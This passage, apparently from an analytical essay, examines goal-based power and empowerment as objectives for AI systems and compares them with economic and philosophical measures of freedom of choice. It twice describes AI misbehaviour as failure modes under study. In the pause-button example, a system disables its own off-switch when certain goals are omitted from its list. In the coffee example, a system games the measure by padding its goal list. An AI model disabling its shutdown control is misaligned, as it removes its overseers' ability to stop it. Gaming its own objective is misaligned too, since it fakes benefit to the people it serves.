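Seven further axioms lead to this formula. Four of them require that the labels of the goals don't matter, that raising any C raises the total, that a goal with the same C in two situations doesn't affect which situation ranks higher, and that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Together, these four mean that the measure must apply the same function to every C and add the results. A fifth axiom, reliability preference, requires that moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so the function must curve upwards. The sixth requires that delaying everything equally doesn't change a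 ranking, which leaves only powers of C with an exponent above 1. The seventh requires that the power from two unrelated sets of choices adds up, which produces the logarithm. For example, four goals in one area of life and two in another make eight combinations, and log₂ 8 = log₂ 4 + log₂ 2.

Two of these axioms are judgments about what matters in a life. Suppose a woman recovering from a stroke has an 80% chance of walking again and a 20% chance of playing the violin again, and an AI system can shift ten percentage points from either goal to the other. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, the sum is now 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. It rises to 0.82 if the system shifts the points to walking and falls to 0.58 if it shifts them to the violin. The sum doesn't depend on which goal has which probability, so if the violin had the 80% chance, the system would reduce her chance of walking to improve her chance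 of playing.

The axioms don't determine how far above 1 the exponent ζ should be. Three goals that a person can attain with certainty contribute 3 to the sum at any ζ. Eight goals with a 50% chance each contribute about 4 at ζ = 1.01 but only 2 at ζ = 2. The eight goals therefore rank higher when ζ is below about 1.42, and the three certain goals rank higher above that. A parent who needs a secure income might want a high exponent, while a young actor with many long shots might want a low one.

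The exponent also affects comparisons in which nothing depends on chance. Suppose the goal list contains each of the 8 shops and each of the 32 specialisms. The person can be in any shop after one term and in any specialism after five, so

Post: I = log₂ (8γ^ζ)

Course: I = log₂ (32γ^5ζ)

With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, the Post has 2.70 bits and the Course has 3.48. With ζ = 4, the Post has 2.39 and the Course 1.96. Raising C to a power makes every delay more costly, because the effective discount factor is γ^ζ, which falls from 0.81 to 0.66. A designer who raised ζ to protect people from risk would also make the AI system less patient. (Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to some goal, a condition they call coverage. A catch-all goal such as "not yet settled" would meet it here by adding 1 to both sums, which leaves the order unchanged.)

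The meaning of the exponent ζ depends on the pragmatic choice behind C. To illustrate reliability preference, Heitzig and Potham say that a person has more power if she can choose between two certain outcomes than between two coin tosses. With two different goals on each coin and no discounting, the certain outcomes contribute 2 at ζ = 2 and the coin tosses contribute 4 × (1/2)² = 1. But the six axioms also allow the designer to square the later values of C before averaging them and take the square root afterwards. An even chance then has a C of √0.5 (about 0.71) instead of 0.5, and the coin tosses contribute 4 × (√0.5)² = 2. The two situations tie, so the axioms alone don't guarantee the preference that ζ is meant to express.

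Heitzig and Potham call γ, ζ and four others "normative parameters". One of the four governs trade-offs between people. The other three apply even with only one person. They determine how the system discounts her later power, and how strongly it avoids uneven power over time and uncertainty about her power.

The parameter η (eta) controls how strongly the system avoids unevenness in a person's power over time. For a future without uncertainty, the system tries to minimise the sum of 2^(−η × power) over the coming steps. Suppose one plan gives a person 4 bits and then 1 bit, and another gives her 2 bits both times. If we leave out discounting and set the parameter for trade-offs between people to 1, the totals at η = 1 are 0.56 and 0.50, so the system picks the steady plan. At η = 0.1 they are 1.69 and 1.74, so it picks the uneven one. The axioms for this step also allow a plain sum of her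 power over time, but the researchers chose a formula that penalises unevenness because they wanted the AI system to have an incentive to avoid it.

### How it compares with channel capacity

The faulty panel from the introduction shows how the two measures differ. A person who wants a particular lamp can light it with a probability of 0.9. With the two lamps as the only goals, no discounting and ζ = 1, her goal-based power is log₂ (0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits, and her empowerment is 0.53 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a single choice by a perfectly rational person, goal-based power is never below empowerment if ζ = 1 and each outcome is a goal. For a higher ζ, it is never below the maximum of

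I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) H(S′ | A)

The second term is a penalty for the randomness that remains once she has acted.

The relationship does not hold for people who make mistakes. If the wiring were perfect but the person pressed the wrong button 40% of the time, her empowerment would be 1 bit, because the maximum assumes she makes no mistakes. Her goal-based power would be log₂ 1.2, or 0.26 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a bound in the other direction. If a person reliably attains whichever goal she has, someone watching could work out her goal from what happened, so her actions must carry at least that much information. For N mutually exclusive goals and a power I of at least 0, her empowerment, in the whole-path version, is at least

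c × I + (1 − c) × log₂ ((N − 2^I) / (N − 1)), where c = 2^I / N

For the faulty panel this gives 0.53 bits, which equals its empowerment. High goal-based power therefore guarantees some empowerment, but the board of switches shows that high empowerment does not guarantee any goal-based power. Heitzig also co-wrote this paper, but its version of the measure allows ζ = 1 and drops the coverage requirement, so the measure's inventors haven't settled on one set of conditions.

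### The best length for a menu

An AI system that maximises empowerment would offer a person as many options as it could, since each new outcome adds to the count. Goal-based power sets a limit, because longer menus lead to more mistakes. Heitzig and Potham use a standard model of imperfect choice in which a parameter β measures how reliably someone picks what she wants. From a menu of k options, she picks the right one with probability

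e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she stops making mistakes. Each extra option adds a goal she could attain but lowers her chance of attaining the others. The two effects balance at

k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

The table gives the best whole number of options for several exponents, and the probability that she then gets what she wants.

| Exponent ζ | Best menu, β = 2 | Gets what she wants | Best menu, β = 3 | Gets what she wants |
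|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13 options | 38% | 38 options | 35% |
| 2 | 6 options | 60% | 19 options | 53% |
| 3 | 3 options | 79% | 10 options | 69% |

A psychologist could estimate β by counting someone's mistakes, but not the exponent ζ, which determines how many mistakes are acceptable in return for more choice. As β rises, a person's success rate on the best menu approaches 1 − 1/ζ. With ζ = 2, even a very careful person would get the wrong thing about half the time, because the system would keep lengthening the menu until her success rate fell that far. With β = 3, for example, she would get what she wants 53% of the time from 19 options, but 91% of the time from 3. Many people would accept a long menu for films but not for surgery, and a single exponent can't express both preferences.

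### The argument for an exponent of 2

Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 as a natural choice, mainly because of a symmetry. Suppose there are k possible outcomes, each of which is a goal. If the person can bring about whichever she likes, her power is log₂ k. If the same outcome happens whatever she does, her power is 0. If chance picks one of the k outcomes whatever she does, each C is 1/k and her power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. They describe the person as all-powerful in the first case, and in the third they describe her as powerless and nature as all-powerful. They argue that her power in the third case should therefore be as far below zero as it is above zero in the first, which requires ζ = 2.

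The argument depends on where zero falls, and zero is only the score of someone with one guaranteed outcome. With eight possible jobs, the symmetry means that a worker who gets a job by lottery ranks 3 bits below one whom an official assigns to a fixed job, who in turn ranks 3 bits below one who can choose freely. But neither of the first two workers has any say, and empowerment gives both 0 bits. Someone might reasonably think that the lottery is worse than the fixed assignment because it makes planning harder, or that it is no worse at all. The symmetry gives no reason to think it is worse by exactly as much as free choice is better.

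The argument also conflicts with the coverage requirement in the same paper. If the present state always belongs to some goal, the sum is at least 1 and power can't be negative. Adding a goal for the starting state to the example with eight jobs gives log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits for free choice, log₂ 2 = 1 bit for the fixed job and log₂ 1.125 = 0.17 bits for the lottery. Free choice is now 2.17 bits above the fixed job and the lottery is 0.83 bits below it, and no exponent would make these gaps equal. The argument fitted the 2025 version better, because Heitzig and Potham allowed negative scores there and listed a range symmetric around zero as a desired property.

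Their other two reasons are that ζ = 2 makes the formula with the randomness penalty particularly simple and connects the measure to collision entropy, an established quantity in information theory. These are good reasons for a mathematician to study this case first, but they are irrelevant to how much security a person should give up for a wider choice.

### When the AI system asks for confirmation

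Suppose a person wants an AI system to do either A or B, and neither can be undone. The system commits in advance to act only when she has given the same instruction k times, once as an order and k − 1 times as a confirmation. Each input is a mistake with probability ε. If all k inputs are right, she gets what she wants. If all k are wrong, the system does the wrong thing. If they disagree, the process starts again. Each input takes one time step, so her capability is

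C = γᵏp / (1 − γᵏq), where p = (1 − ε)ᵏ and q = 1 − p − εᵏ

Here p is the chance that one round succeeds and q is the chance that it has to start again. The table gives C for an error rate of 10%.

| Discount factor γ | Order only | Order and one confirmation | Order and two confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | **0.810** | 0.768 | 0.662 |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | **0.964** | 0.958 |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.985 | **0.995** |

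The best total number of inputs is therefore 1, 2 or 3, depending on the discount factor γ. At a γ of 0.999, a third confirmation would bring C back down to 0.994. The exponent has no effect here because both goals have the same C. A system with a γ of 0.9 obeys an irreversible order at once, even though its model accounts for one order in ten being a mistake, while a system with a γ of 0.99 checks first.

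A small modelling decision can have the same effect. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham didn't discount the first round of inputs, and a γ of 0.99 led to three inputs. The 2026 version discounts every round, and the result is two inputs.

The best number of inputs doesn't always rise with the error rate. At a γ of 0.99, it is 2 for an error rate of 10%, 3 for 20%, and 1 for 49%. Confirmations from someone who is almost guessing provide very little information and often cancel a correct order.

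The main difficulty is that the same discount factor applies both to the few seconds spent confirming an order and to the user's whole life. If an input takes five seconds, a γ of 0.99 halves the value of any goal in under six minutes, so a qualification that takes years is worth almost nothing. A designer who wanted a yearly discount factor of 0.95 would have to set γ to about 0.999999992 per input. With an error rate of 10%, the system would then require eight inputs for every irreversible order. Most people would find this maddening when sending an email, which is hard to undo but rarely needs seven confirmations.

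The calculation also assumes that the system gives weight only to her power at the start of the exchange. If it also gave weight to her later power, it would have another reason to ask, because she keeps the choice until the system acts. Heitzig and Potham expect it to obey eventually, since otherwise she could never attain either goal.

### What belongs on the list

The goal list raises the same problem as the grouping. Suppose γ is so close to 1 that delay hardly matters, and leave out the catch-all goal. The Post and the Course then have these scores:

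| Goals on the list | Post | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Each shop and each specialism | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| Each shop and each of the two occupations | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| "Clerk" once and each of the two occupations | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| "Clerk" once and each specialism | 0 bits | 5 bits |

Listing "clerk in shop 1" to "clerk in shop 8" as separate goals counts one job eight times, which adds 3 bits to the Post's score. In the second row, this is enough to keep the person in the clerk's job.

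A goal list gives the designer more freedom than a grouping of states because goals, unlike groups, can overlap. A list may contain "work in a shop", "work near the sea" and "work in the shop by the harbour", and a person who takes the harbour job attains all three. Listing the same action twice leaves empowerment unchanged, but listing slight variants of a goal raises goal-based power. The number of variants therefore acts as a weight, even though the axioms seem to treat all goals equally. The breadth of a goal matters too, because "live by the sea" is easier to attain than "live in the white house on the harbour" and usually has a higher C.

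Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that having to specify a list invites error and manipulation, because some goals may come in many more variations than others and some may be much broader. They hope to derive the list from what large language models have learned about human goals in general, which would avoid collecting data about any particular person. But such a list would probably reflect what people tend to write about. People have published thousands of plans for losing weight and far fewer for looking after a dying parent, so it could contain many versions of the first goal and only one of the second.

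The list even affects whether people can switch the AI system off. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a system can enable or disable its own pause button. The person has more power while the system is running, because it helps her. The button adds 1 bit, because the list includes having the system paused and having it unpaused as separate goals. The system roughly compares this bit with the power she would lose by using the button, and enables the button if

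p × γ × d < 1

where p is the chance that she presses the button at any step, d is the number of bits she loses while the system is paused, and γ is here the system's own discount factor. With a d of 10 and a γ of 0.99, the formula gives a limit of about 10% for p, and the researchers' simulation gives 1 in 11. If the designer left the two pause goals off the list, the button would add nothing, the 1 would become a 0, and the system would disable the button however seldom she was likely to press it.

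### Making every state a goal

To avoid writing a list, Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state in the AI system's model of the world as a possible goal. If no two courses of events lead to the same state, and the person's behaviour at each step depends only on which state she is trying to reach next, the system can compute her power recursively:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × Σ Pr(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states, and Pr(s′) is the probability that she reaches s′ when she tries to. The 1 stands for the present state, which she has already reached. The system no longer has to go through the goals one by one, so the calculation is also faster.

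With γ close to 1, the Post has 9 states (the start and 8 shops) if she never moves again, so its score is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The Course has 63 states over its five terms, including the positions along the way, so its score is 5.98 bits. Suppose the model also records which of 10 counters she works at in each shop, and she can choose the counter. The Post then has 81 states and scores 6.34 bits, which ranks it above the Course. Her job and training are the same, and the ranking changed only because the modeler described the shops in more detail.

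Details that she can't control lower the score. Suppose the model records whether each shop is busy or quiet instead of the counters, and the two conditions are equally likely whatever she does. Every shop becomes two states, and she can reach each of them only half the time. With ζ = 2, the two states together contribute 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2, whereas the single state contributed 1. The Post's score falls from 3.17 to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Empowerment would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on differences that the person can't influence. A designer who described outdoor work, including the weather, in more realistic detail than office work would therefore push people into offices.

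In most models, different courses of events can lead to the same state. Heitzig and Potham say that the formula still works, but that each goal is then a whole sequence of states. This brings back the problem with counting paths. If the clerk can change shops every term, there are 37,449 possible sequences of up to five terms, and the Post has 15.19 bits, compared with 5.98 for the Course. Dividing time into months instead of terms would widen the gap.

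Heitzig and Potham saw part of the difficulty in 2025, when they rejected single states as goals because the resulting list "would not behave well under world model refinements". The later paper offers the idea only as an alternative in an appendix. The idea removes one source of bias, since nobody can favour a goal by listing more versions of it. But it leaves the decision to whoever chooses the model's level of detail, perhaps an engineer trying to save memory, or to a training process that nobody designed with people's lives in mind.

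The AI system itself might also influence the decision. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in training the world model, setting its level of detail or choosing the goals could lead to "wishful thinking", in which the model is convenient but inaccurate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues go further and say that a system maximising goal-based power can game the choice of its goal list. They have announced a companion manuscript on this failure and a change to the system's architecture that would repair it.

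A system that updates its own list could game the measure this way. Suppose it can reliably make a person coffee. If it learns to distinguish 64 kinds of coffee and lists each as a goal, it raises her power by up to 6 bits, more than the whole Course would. This takes far less effort than helping her through five terms of training. Fixing the list before the system starts work would prevent it from adding the coffees, but someone would still have to decide how many of them to list.

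## The older dispute over measuring freedom without values

When economists and political philosophers tried to measure freedom of choice, they faced the same problem of what to list and how much each entry should count. Economists had usually judged a choice by the option a person took. Amartya Sen and others argued that the options she turned down matter too. In an example from Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, a graduate named Jill wants to be a civil engineer. On the usual view, she is as well off when engineering is her only possible career as when she picks it from many. Economists who disagreed needed a way to compare opportunity sets, the collections of options open to a person, by how much freedom they offer.

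### Three axioms that lead to counting

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for comparing the freedom offered by different sets of options. A ≿ B means that set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B means that it offers more, and A ∼ B means that the two offer the same amount.

1. **Indifference between no-choice situations.** All sets with a single option offer the same freedom: {x} ∼ {y}.
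2. **Strict monotonicity.** Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
3. **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change their order. If x belongs to neither A nor B, then A ≿ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≿ B ∪ {x}.

They also assumed that the ranking is transitive, so that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Their theorem is that only one ranking meets all these conditions:

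A ≿ B exactly when A has at least as many options as B

The proof swaps one option at a time. To compare {a, b} with {c, d}, it starts from {a} ∼ {c}, which the first axiom guarantees. Adding b to both gives {a, b} ∼ {c, b}. The first axiom also gives {b} ∼ {d}, and adding c to both gives {b, c} ∼ {d, c}. So {a, b} ∼ {c, d}, and longer chains of swaps show that any two sets of equal size tie. Also, {a, b} ≻ {a}, and adding c to both gives {a, b, c} ≻ {a, c}, so an extra option always increases freedom. When one set is larger than another, removing options from it until the sizes match leaves a set that ties with the smaller one, so the full larger set ranks above the smaller one.

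Deterministic empowerment gives the same ranking, because the logarithm of a count rises whenever the count does. Anyone who accepts the three axioms for reachable outcomes must therefore rank situations as empowerment does. But the theorem assumes that somebody has already decided which options count as different. It holds whether the list contains 8 shops and 32 specialisms, which favours the Course, or 8 places and one building, which favours the Post.

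The axioms fit a list of outcomes but not a list of actions, because adding a duplicate action doesn't increase empowerment, which violates strict monotonicity.

Foster weakened the axioms to test how much each contributes. If the axioms require only that an extra option not reduce freedom, they allow one other ranking, in which all sets tie. He also dropped the half of the independence axiom about removing a shared option, because that half can fail. If one excellent option makes two unequal sets equally good, removing it should make them unequal again. The axioms then allow counting options up to a limit, beyond which more options add nothing. With a limit of 8, the Post and the Course would tie after five terms. All these rankings still ignore what the options are, which Foster attributes to the first axiom.

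### Near-duplicate options

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". Garnett's *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* recounts their example, in which a choice between a blue car and a train seems to offer more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one. The axioms rule this out, because a red car alone ties with a train alone, and adding the blue car to both must preserve the tie. Pattanaik and Xu blamed the independence axiom, which ignores how similar the options are. The philosopher Lawrence Crocker had made the same point about careers in 1980, arguing that someone who can be a baseball pitcher or a poet seems freer than someone who can be a pitcher or a shortstop, another baseball position.

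This objection also applies to empowerment. If every vehicle is a separate outcome, both pairs score 1 bit. Grouping outcomes by type of vehicle gives the car and the train 1 bit and the two cars 0. That puts the pairs in the order most people expect, but it also gives no value to having the second car, even for someone who hates blue.

In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) tried to account for similarity between options by looking at the range they cover. Each option is a point in a space with several dimensions, and a new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the convex hull of the others, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them. On a single dimension, the hull is the interval between the lowest and highest values. If a woman can work 10 hours a week or 60, the option of working 35 adds no freedom by this measure.

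One of the reasons Klemisch-Ahlert gives is that people often choose repeatedly. Someone who can eat meat or fish each day can arrange any mixture over a month, so a dish that is half of each adds little. But a parent can't alternate between a 10-hour job and a 60-hour one, and the 35-hour job may be the only one she would want. The method also requires choosing the dimensions. A map would put the red and blue cars in the same place, while a colour chart would put them far apart.

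### What people have reason to value

Sen's objection goes further because it concerns the worth of the options as well as their similarity. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, treats goods and incomes as means and argues for judging freedom by the lives a person could lead with them. He later described what matters as the real freedom to do and be what people value and have reason to value. The phrase "have reason to value" matters because a girl whose family taught her that study is for boys may have good reason to value an education she doesn't want. For Sen, nobody can say how much freedom a set of options offers without considering what the options are worth.

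Even the comparison of single options then becomes doubtful. Klemisch-Ahlert imagines one option that brings good nutrition and the basic liberties, and another that brings starvation and severe restrictions. Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom makes them equal, since neither leaves any choice. Empowerment does the same, giving 0 bits to both. Without that axiom, each option x can have its own weight α(x), and the freedom of a set becomes the sum of the weights:

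freedom of A = Σ α(x), over the options x in A

This weighted count still satisfies the other two axioms. Suppose each shop has a weight of 1. After five terms, the Course has the higher total if each specialism has a weight above 1/4, and the Post does if the weight is below 1/4. Klemisch-Ahlert proves that all choices of positive weights give the same ranking of two sets only when one set contains every option in the other.

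A defender of counting could reply that nobody knows which options a person will value, so equal weights are the natural choice. Foster describes a method that the economist Kenneth Arrow suggested for computing freedom under this kind of uncertainty. It assigns a probability to each set of preferences the person might turn out to have, then uses those probabilities to average how good the best available option would be. When every possible ranking of the options is equally likely, this can reduce to counting. The method resembles the averaging over random rewards in Turner and colleagues' measure of power.

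The example of the two cars and the train shows how much the scores depend on the probabilities assigned to the rankings. A person's favourite of the three vehicles gets 3 points, the next gets 2 and the last gets 1. In the first column of scores, all six rankings are equally likely. The second column excludes the two rankings that put the train between the cars, on the assumption that people care more about the type of vehicle than its colour.

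| Options open to her | All six rankings | Train never between the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Any one vehicle | 2 | 2 |
| Red car and blue car | 2.67 | 2.5 |
| Blue car and train | 2.67 | 2.75 |
| All three | 3 | 3 |

Counting agrees with the first column, so it gives the same ranking as assuming that a person is as likely to rank a train between two nearly identical cars as in any other position. That assumption probably doesn't describe most travellers. Someone who knows nothing about Jill in particular still knows a good deal about people, and equal weights ignore this knowledge.

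Charles Taylor's 1979 essay *What's wrong with negative liberty* compares Albania with Britain to argue against measuring freedom by counting restricted acts. Albania's communist government had banned religion. In London, only a minority worshipped in public, but nearly everyone who crossed the city had to stop at traffic lights, of which Albania had few. A count of restricted acts might therefore rank Albania as the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd and concluded that we judge a restriction by the importance of the purposes it blocks.

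How far Taylor's objection applies to empowerment depends on what the measure counts as an outcome. Suppose a woman drives through 20 junctions in a day and, without traffic lights, could either cross each one at once or wait a minute. In the evening she can go to any of 5 places of worship or stay at home. If the measure counts whole paths, the lights remove 20 bits and a ban on worship removes only log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, so the objection applies. If it counts only where she is in the evening, the lights remove nothing and the ban still removes 2.58 bits. The ban is then the greater loss, as Taylor wanted, but only because waiting at a light doesn't affect where she can be in the evening. A law that closed 5 cafés, on an evening when she could have gone to any of them or stayed at home, would also remove 2.58 bits, because counting outcomes cannot distinguish losing a café from losing a church.

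### Carter's case for a value-free measure

The political philosopher Ian Carter defended counting against this kind of objection, most fully in his 1999 book *A Measure of Freedom*. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview about his work, Carter (2021) starts from how people argue about politics. They say that a society should be freer, or that its members should have equal freedom, and they treat freedom as good in itself. These claims make sense only if freedom comes in amounts.

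Carter distinguishes two kinds of value. The specific value of a freedom comes from what it allows, so the freedom to see a doctor is valuable because health is. The non-specific value of freedom is the value of having options, whatever they are. If freedom had only specific value, the question of how free someone is overall would be redundant once we had a full account of each separate freedom and its worth. Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka drew that conclusion, and Carter thinks they did so because they considered only measures based on the value of the options.

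Garnett sets out reasons to think that freedom also has non-specific value. Our judgments about which options are worthwhile may be wrong, and we are less likely to discover this if nobody can act on a different view. Everyone can learn from other people's experiments in living. Acting on one's own judgment is part of a good life, and it is unfair to force people to accept reasons that they reasonably reject. Most of these reasons apply even to options that nobody now considers worthwhile. A measure that gave such options no weight would miss their contribution to freedom's non-specific value, so Carter concludes that the amount of freedom must be independent of what the options are worth.

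This is probably also the best philosophical case for empowerment. An AI system that doesn't know what a person wants, and might guess wrong, has a reason to keep open even the options it thinks are pointless. The case doesn't require all options to be equally good. Someone who thinks a church matters more than a café can still want a measure of how much choice there is, to use alongside other measures.

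A value-free measure of freedom needs a value-free way of telling options apart. Ordinary descriptions of actions don't provide one, because the same action fits many descriptions. A woman who buys soap also spends money, pleases a shopkeeper and walks down an aisle. Carter therefore distinguishes actions by their physical extent in space and time, and measures freedom by how much a person could change in the physical world. To avoid adding up options that exclude one another, he counts combinations of actions that the person could perform together.

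Carter hoped this would also deal with near-duplicates. He argued that twenty-one brands of washing powder needn't give a shopper three times the freedom of seven, because the first brand already lets her wash her clothes and each further brand adds little more than the act of taking it off the shelf. Matthew Kramer pointed out that Carter's rule about combinations undermines this argument. Suppose she can buy nothing, or buy one brand and then either wash her clothes or leave them. Seven brands give 15 combinations and twenty-one give 43, because washing is counted once for each brand. Carter conceded that his formula might be at fault. Deterministic empowerment has the same weakness, since it gives 3.91 bits for seven brands and 5.43 for twenty-one unless the grouping merges the brands.

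Physical extent is a poor measure of how similar options are. Garnett compares a wine list of fifty different varieties with one of fifty merlots. The bottles are the same size and have the same effects on the drinker, so a physical measure treats the two lists almost alike. It also counts moving a boulder as a larger change than signing a marriage certificate.

Robert Sugden raised a more general objection in 2003. He argued that every measure of change depends on some perspective, and asked why Carter should privilege the physicist's over the biologist's or the artist's. If the choice of perspective isn't arbitrary, it must rest on assumptions about what people might normally want to choose, and the measure will then be biased against people who want something original. Sugden concluded that no measure of opportunity can be fully neutral.

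Carter answers by separating three meanings of "neutral". A value-free definition contains no ethical terms. A value-neutral one doesn't imply that any of a given range of ethical views is better than the others, which makes neutrality a matter of degree. A value-independent one can be justified without ethical reasons. Carter claims that a measure of overall freedom should be value-free. He doesn't claim it is value-independent, and he accepts that there can be ethical reasons for focusing on physical change.

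The reply works as a defence of Carter, but it weakens the idea that a measure without ethical terms avoids judgments about what matters. Empowerment is value-free in his sense because its definition mentions only actions, outcomes and probabilities. Grouping by place and grouping by occupation are also value-free. Each puts the person in a different situation, and choosing between them calls for the kind of ethical reason that Carter allows.

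Some of Carter's other arguments depend on features that channel capacity lacks. He thinks Pattanaik and Xu's axioms confuse freedom, choice and freedom of choice. If engineering is the only career open to Jill, she is free to become an engineer but has no choice of career. Her empowerment is 0 bits, so empowerment measures choice rather than freedom. Carter is also concerned with obstacles that other people impose. A soldier who closes a road makes a traveller less free in Carter's sense, while a landslide only makes her less able to travel. Both reduce her empowerment equally. Carter's arguments about how much freedom people owe one another therefore don't apply to empowerment without further work.

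### Kramer's multipliers and Garnett's compromise

Kramer agrees with Carter that freedom has value whatever its content, and that how much freedom a person has depends mainly on the physical extent of the actions open to them. But he adds evaluative multipliers, which give more weight to freedoms that matter more. He argues that although we sometimes misjudge the importance of particular freedoms, we very often get it right, so the risk of error is no reason to avoid such judgments. Kramer still uses physical criteria to decide what counts as one option, and uses evaluation only to decide how much that option adds to a person's freedom.

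Using multipliers can meet Taylor's objection, but whoever sets them decides the answer in advance. On the whole-path figures for the London driver, the ban on worship counts as the larger loss only if each bit of religious choice has more than about 7.7 times the weight of a bit of choice at traffic lights. Few people would object to a multiplier of 10 here. For the Post and the Course, however, some reasonable people would choose a multiplier above the value at which the two tie, and others would choose one below it.

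Kramer tries to limit the multipliers by basing them only on values that freedom serves in general. Carter objects that a multiplier still depends on how valuable it is to be free to do one particular thing, which is specific value. He accepts that specific value matters, but wants it measured separately so that people can see how much freedom there is. In *Freedom Without Trimmings*, Carter (2022) also argues that Kramer's measure creates conceptual problems by sorting freedoms only into valuable and not valuable, when some are valuable, some are harmful and others are neither.

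Carter's advice to keep the measures apart helps anyone reading a score see which part is a count and which part is a judgment. But it doesn't help an AI system that must choose which of two situations to put a person in, because the system has to combine the two parts somehow before it can choose.

Garnett proposes combining the specific value of the options, their variety, and their number. Variety matters because a different kind of option protects better against mistakes than another similar one. If someone wrongly thinks a blue car is the best way to travel, a train is a more useful alternative than a red car. A state that allowed only heterosexual marriage but offered the licence in many fonts would give couples many options but very little variety.

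Garnett accepts that judgments of variety depend on human interests. We think of "poet" and "pitcher" as very different careers because we sort careers by the lives they involve. Someone who sorted them by first letter would group "poet" with "pitcher" and put "shortstop" elsewhere. Still, people who disagree about the value of options often agree about their variety. Two people may agree that contraception and abortion are more different than two packets of the same contraceptive, yet disagree about which pair is better to have. Judgments of variety are therefore less partisan than judgments of value, though they aren't neutral. Garnett keeps the plain count as a safeguard in case the usual way of sorting options is mistaken.

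The safeguard is weaker than it looks, because even a plain count needs a rule for what counts as one option. Garnett relies on Carter's physical approach, or something like it, for this rule. Someone must also decide how much the count should matter compared with variety and worth. Garnett says this depends on how strong the reasons for neutrality are, and that only philosophical argument can settle it.

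### Weighting the differences between options

Some economists give up the attempt to decide whether two options are the same or different, and measure how much they differ. Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, developed a method for sets of species that also works for jobs or vehicles. Each option has attributes, and each attribute has a value. The diversity of a set is the sum of the values of all the attributes that at least one option in it has:

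diversity of A = Σ (value of each attribute found in A)

An attribute counts once, however many options share it. A second car adds its colour but not "being a car", which the first car already supplied. Adding a train would add everything that makes it a train. If every option has one attribute that no other option shares, and all attributes have equal value, the method reduces to counting options.

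After five terms, the Post has 8 positions, 8 places and 1 occupation, and the Course has 32 positions, 1 place and 2 occupations. Suppose each position is an attribute worth 1, and each place and each occupation is a further attribute.

| Value of each place | Value of each occupation | Post | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| 1 | 1 | 17 | 35 |
| 5 | 1 | 49 | 39 |
| 5 | 15 | 63 | 67 |

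With an occupation worth 1, the ranking reverses when a place is worth about 3.6. This method improves on grouping, which must either merge two shops completely or treat them as no more alike than a shop and a hospital. It also makes the judgment visible, since anyone who disagrees with the result can see which number to dispute. But somebody must still supply the values that the method adds up. Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, ask whether BMW's range of cars is more diverse than Mercedes-Benz's. A mechanic and a designer would list different attributes to compare. In biology there may be objective reasons to prefer one classification of species, as Garnett notes, but nobody has a comparable basis for classifying the lives a person might lead.

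The philosopher Patrick Suppes took his weights from behaviour. In *The nature and measurement of freedom*, Suppes (1996) argues that freedom and uncertainty are inseparable, because an observer can't be sure what people will do when they are free to choose. Suppes therefore measures freedom by the entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty per choice over a long series whose statistical pattern stays the same. He applies the idea to markets and elections. If two parties are equally likely to win each election, and earlier results give no clue, the rate is 1 bit per election, and it falls to 0.29 bits if one party wins 95% of the time.

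An entropy measure of freedom weights options by how often people choose them, so nobody has to judge what the options are worth. But custom and pressure affect those frequencies, as they do for effective empowerment. Voters who return the same party 95% of the time get a low score, though they may be just as free to remove it as voters who change parties more often. Entropy also ignores how similar the options are, so a man who drives his red car and his blue car equally often scores as highly as one who divides his journeys equally between a car and a train.

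Channel capacity avoids some of these problems. It takes the maximum over all the ways people could behave, so a safe seat does not lower the voters' score as long as their votes would still decide the result. It also leaves out variety that someone else controls, such as the casual worker's changes of warehouse, which her employer chooses.

A designer can also make channel capacity reflect similarity by adding noise that confuses similar outcomes more often than different ones. Suppose the designer assumes that an observer mistakes a red car for a blue one, or the reverse, 20% of the time, but never mistakes a car for a train. The capacity is then 0.28 bits for the two cars, 1 bit for a car and a train, and 1.15 bits for all three vehicles. Adding the train to one car increases capacity far more than adding a second car does, as Pattanaik and Xu thought it should, but the second car still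 adds something.

The 20% plays the same role as Nehring and Puppe's values, because it reflects how little the designer thinks a car's colour matters. For a car collector, the right figure might be close to zero.

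## How far defensible settings disagree, and what they agree on

A designer has to fix every setting before the measure gives any ranking, so in practice the comparison that matters is between complete combinations of settings. For the Post and the Course, the horizon can be one term or five, the action set can include all the training choices or only the first two, and positions can be counted separately, grouped by occupation, or grouped by place. Earlier sections gave reasons for each option, and the options combine in 12 ways. Each cell names the situation that ranks higher and lists its score first, in bits.

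| Horizon and action set | Every position | By occupation | By place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One term, all choices | Post, 3 to 1 | Course, 1 to 0 | Post, 3 to 0 |
| One term, first two choices | Post, 3 to 1 | Course, 1 to 0 | Post, 3 to 0 |
| Five terms, all choices | Course, 5 to 3 | Course, 1 to 0 | Post, 3 to 0 |
| Five terms, first two choices | Post, 3 to 2 | Course, 1 to 0 | Post, 3 to 0 |

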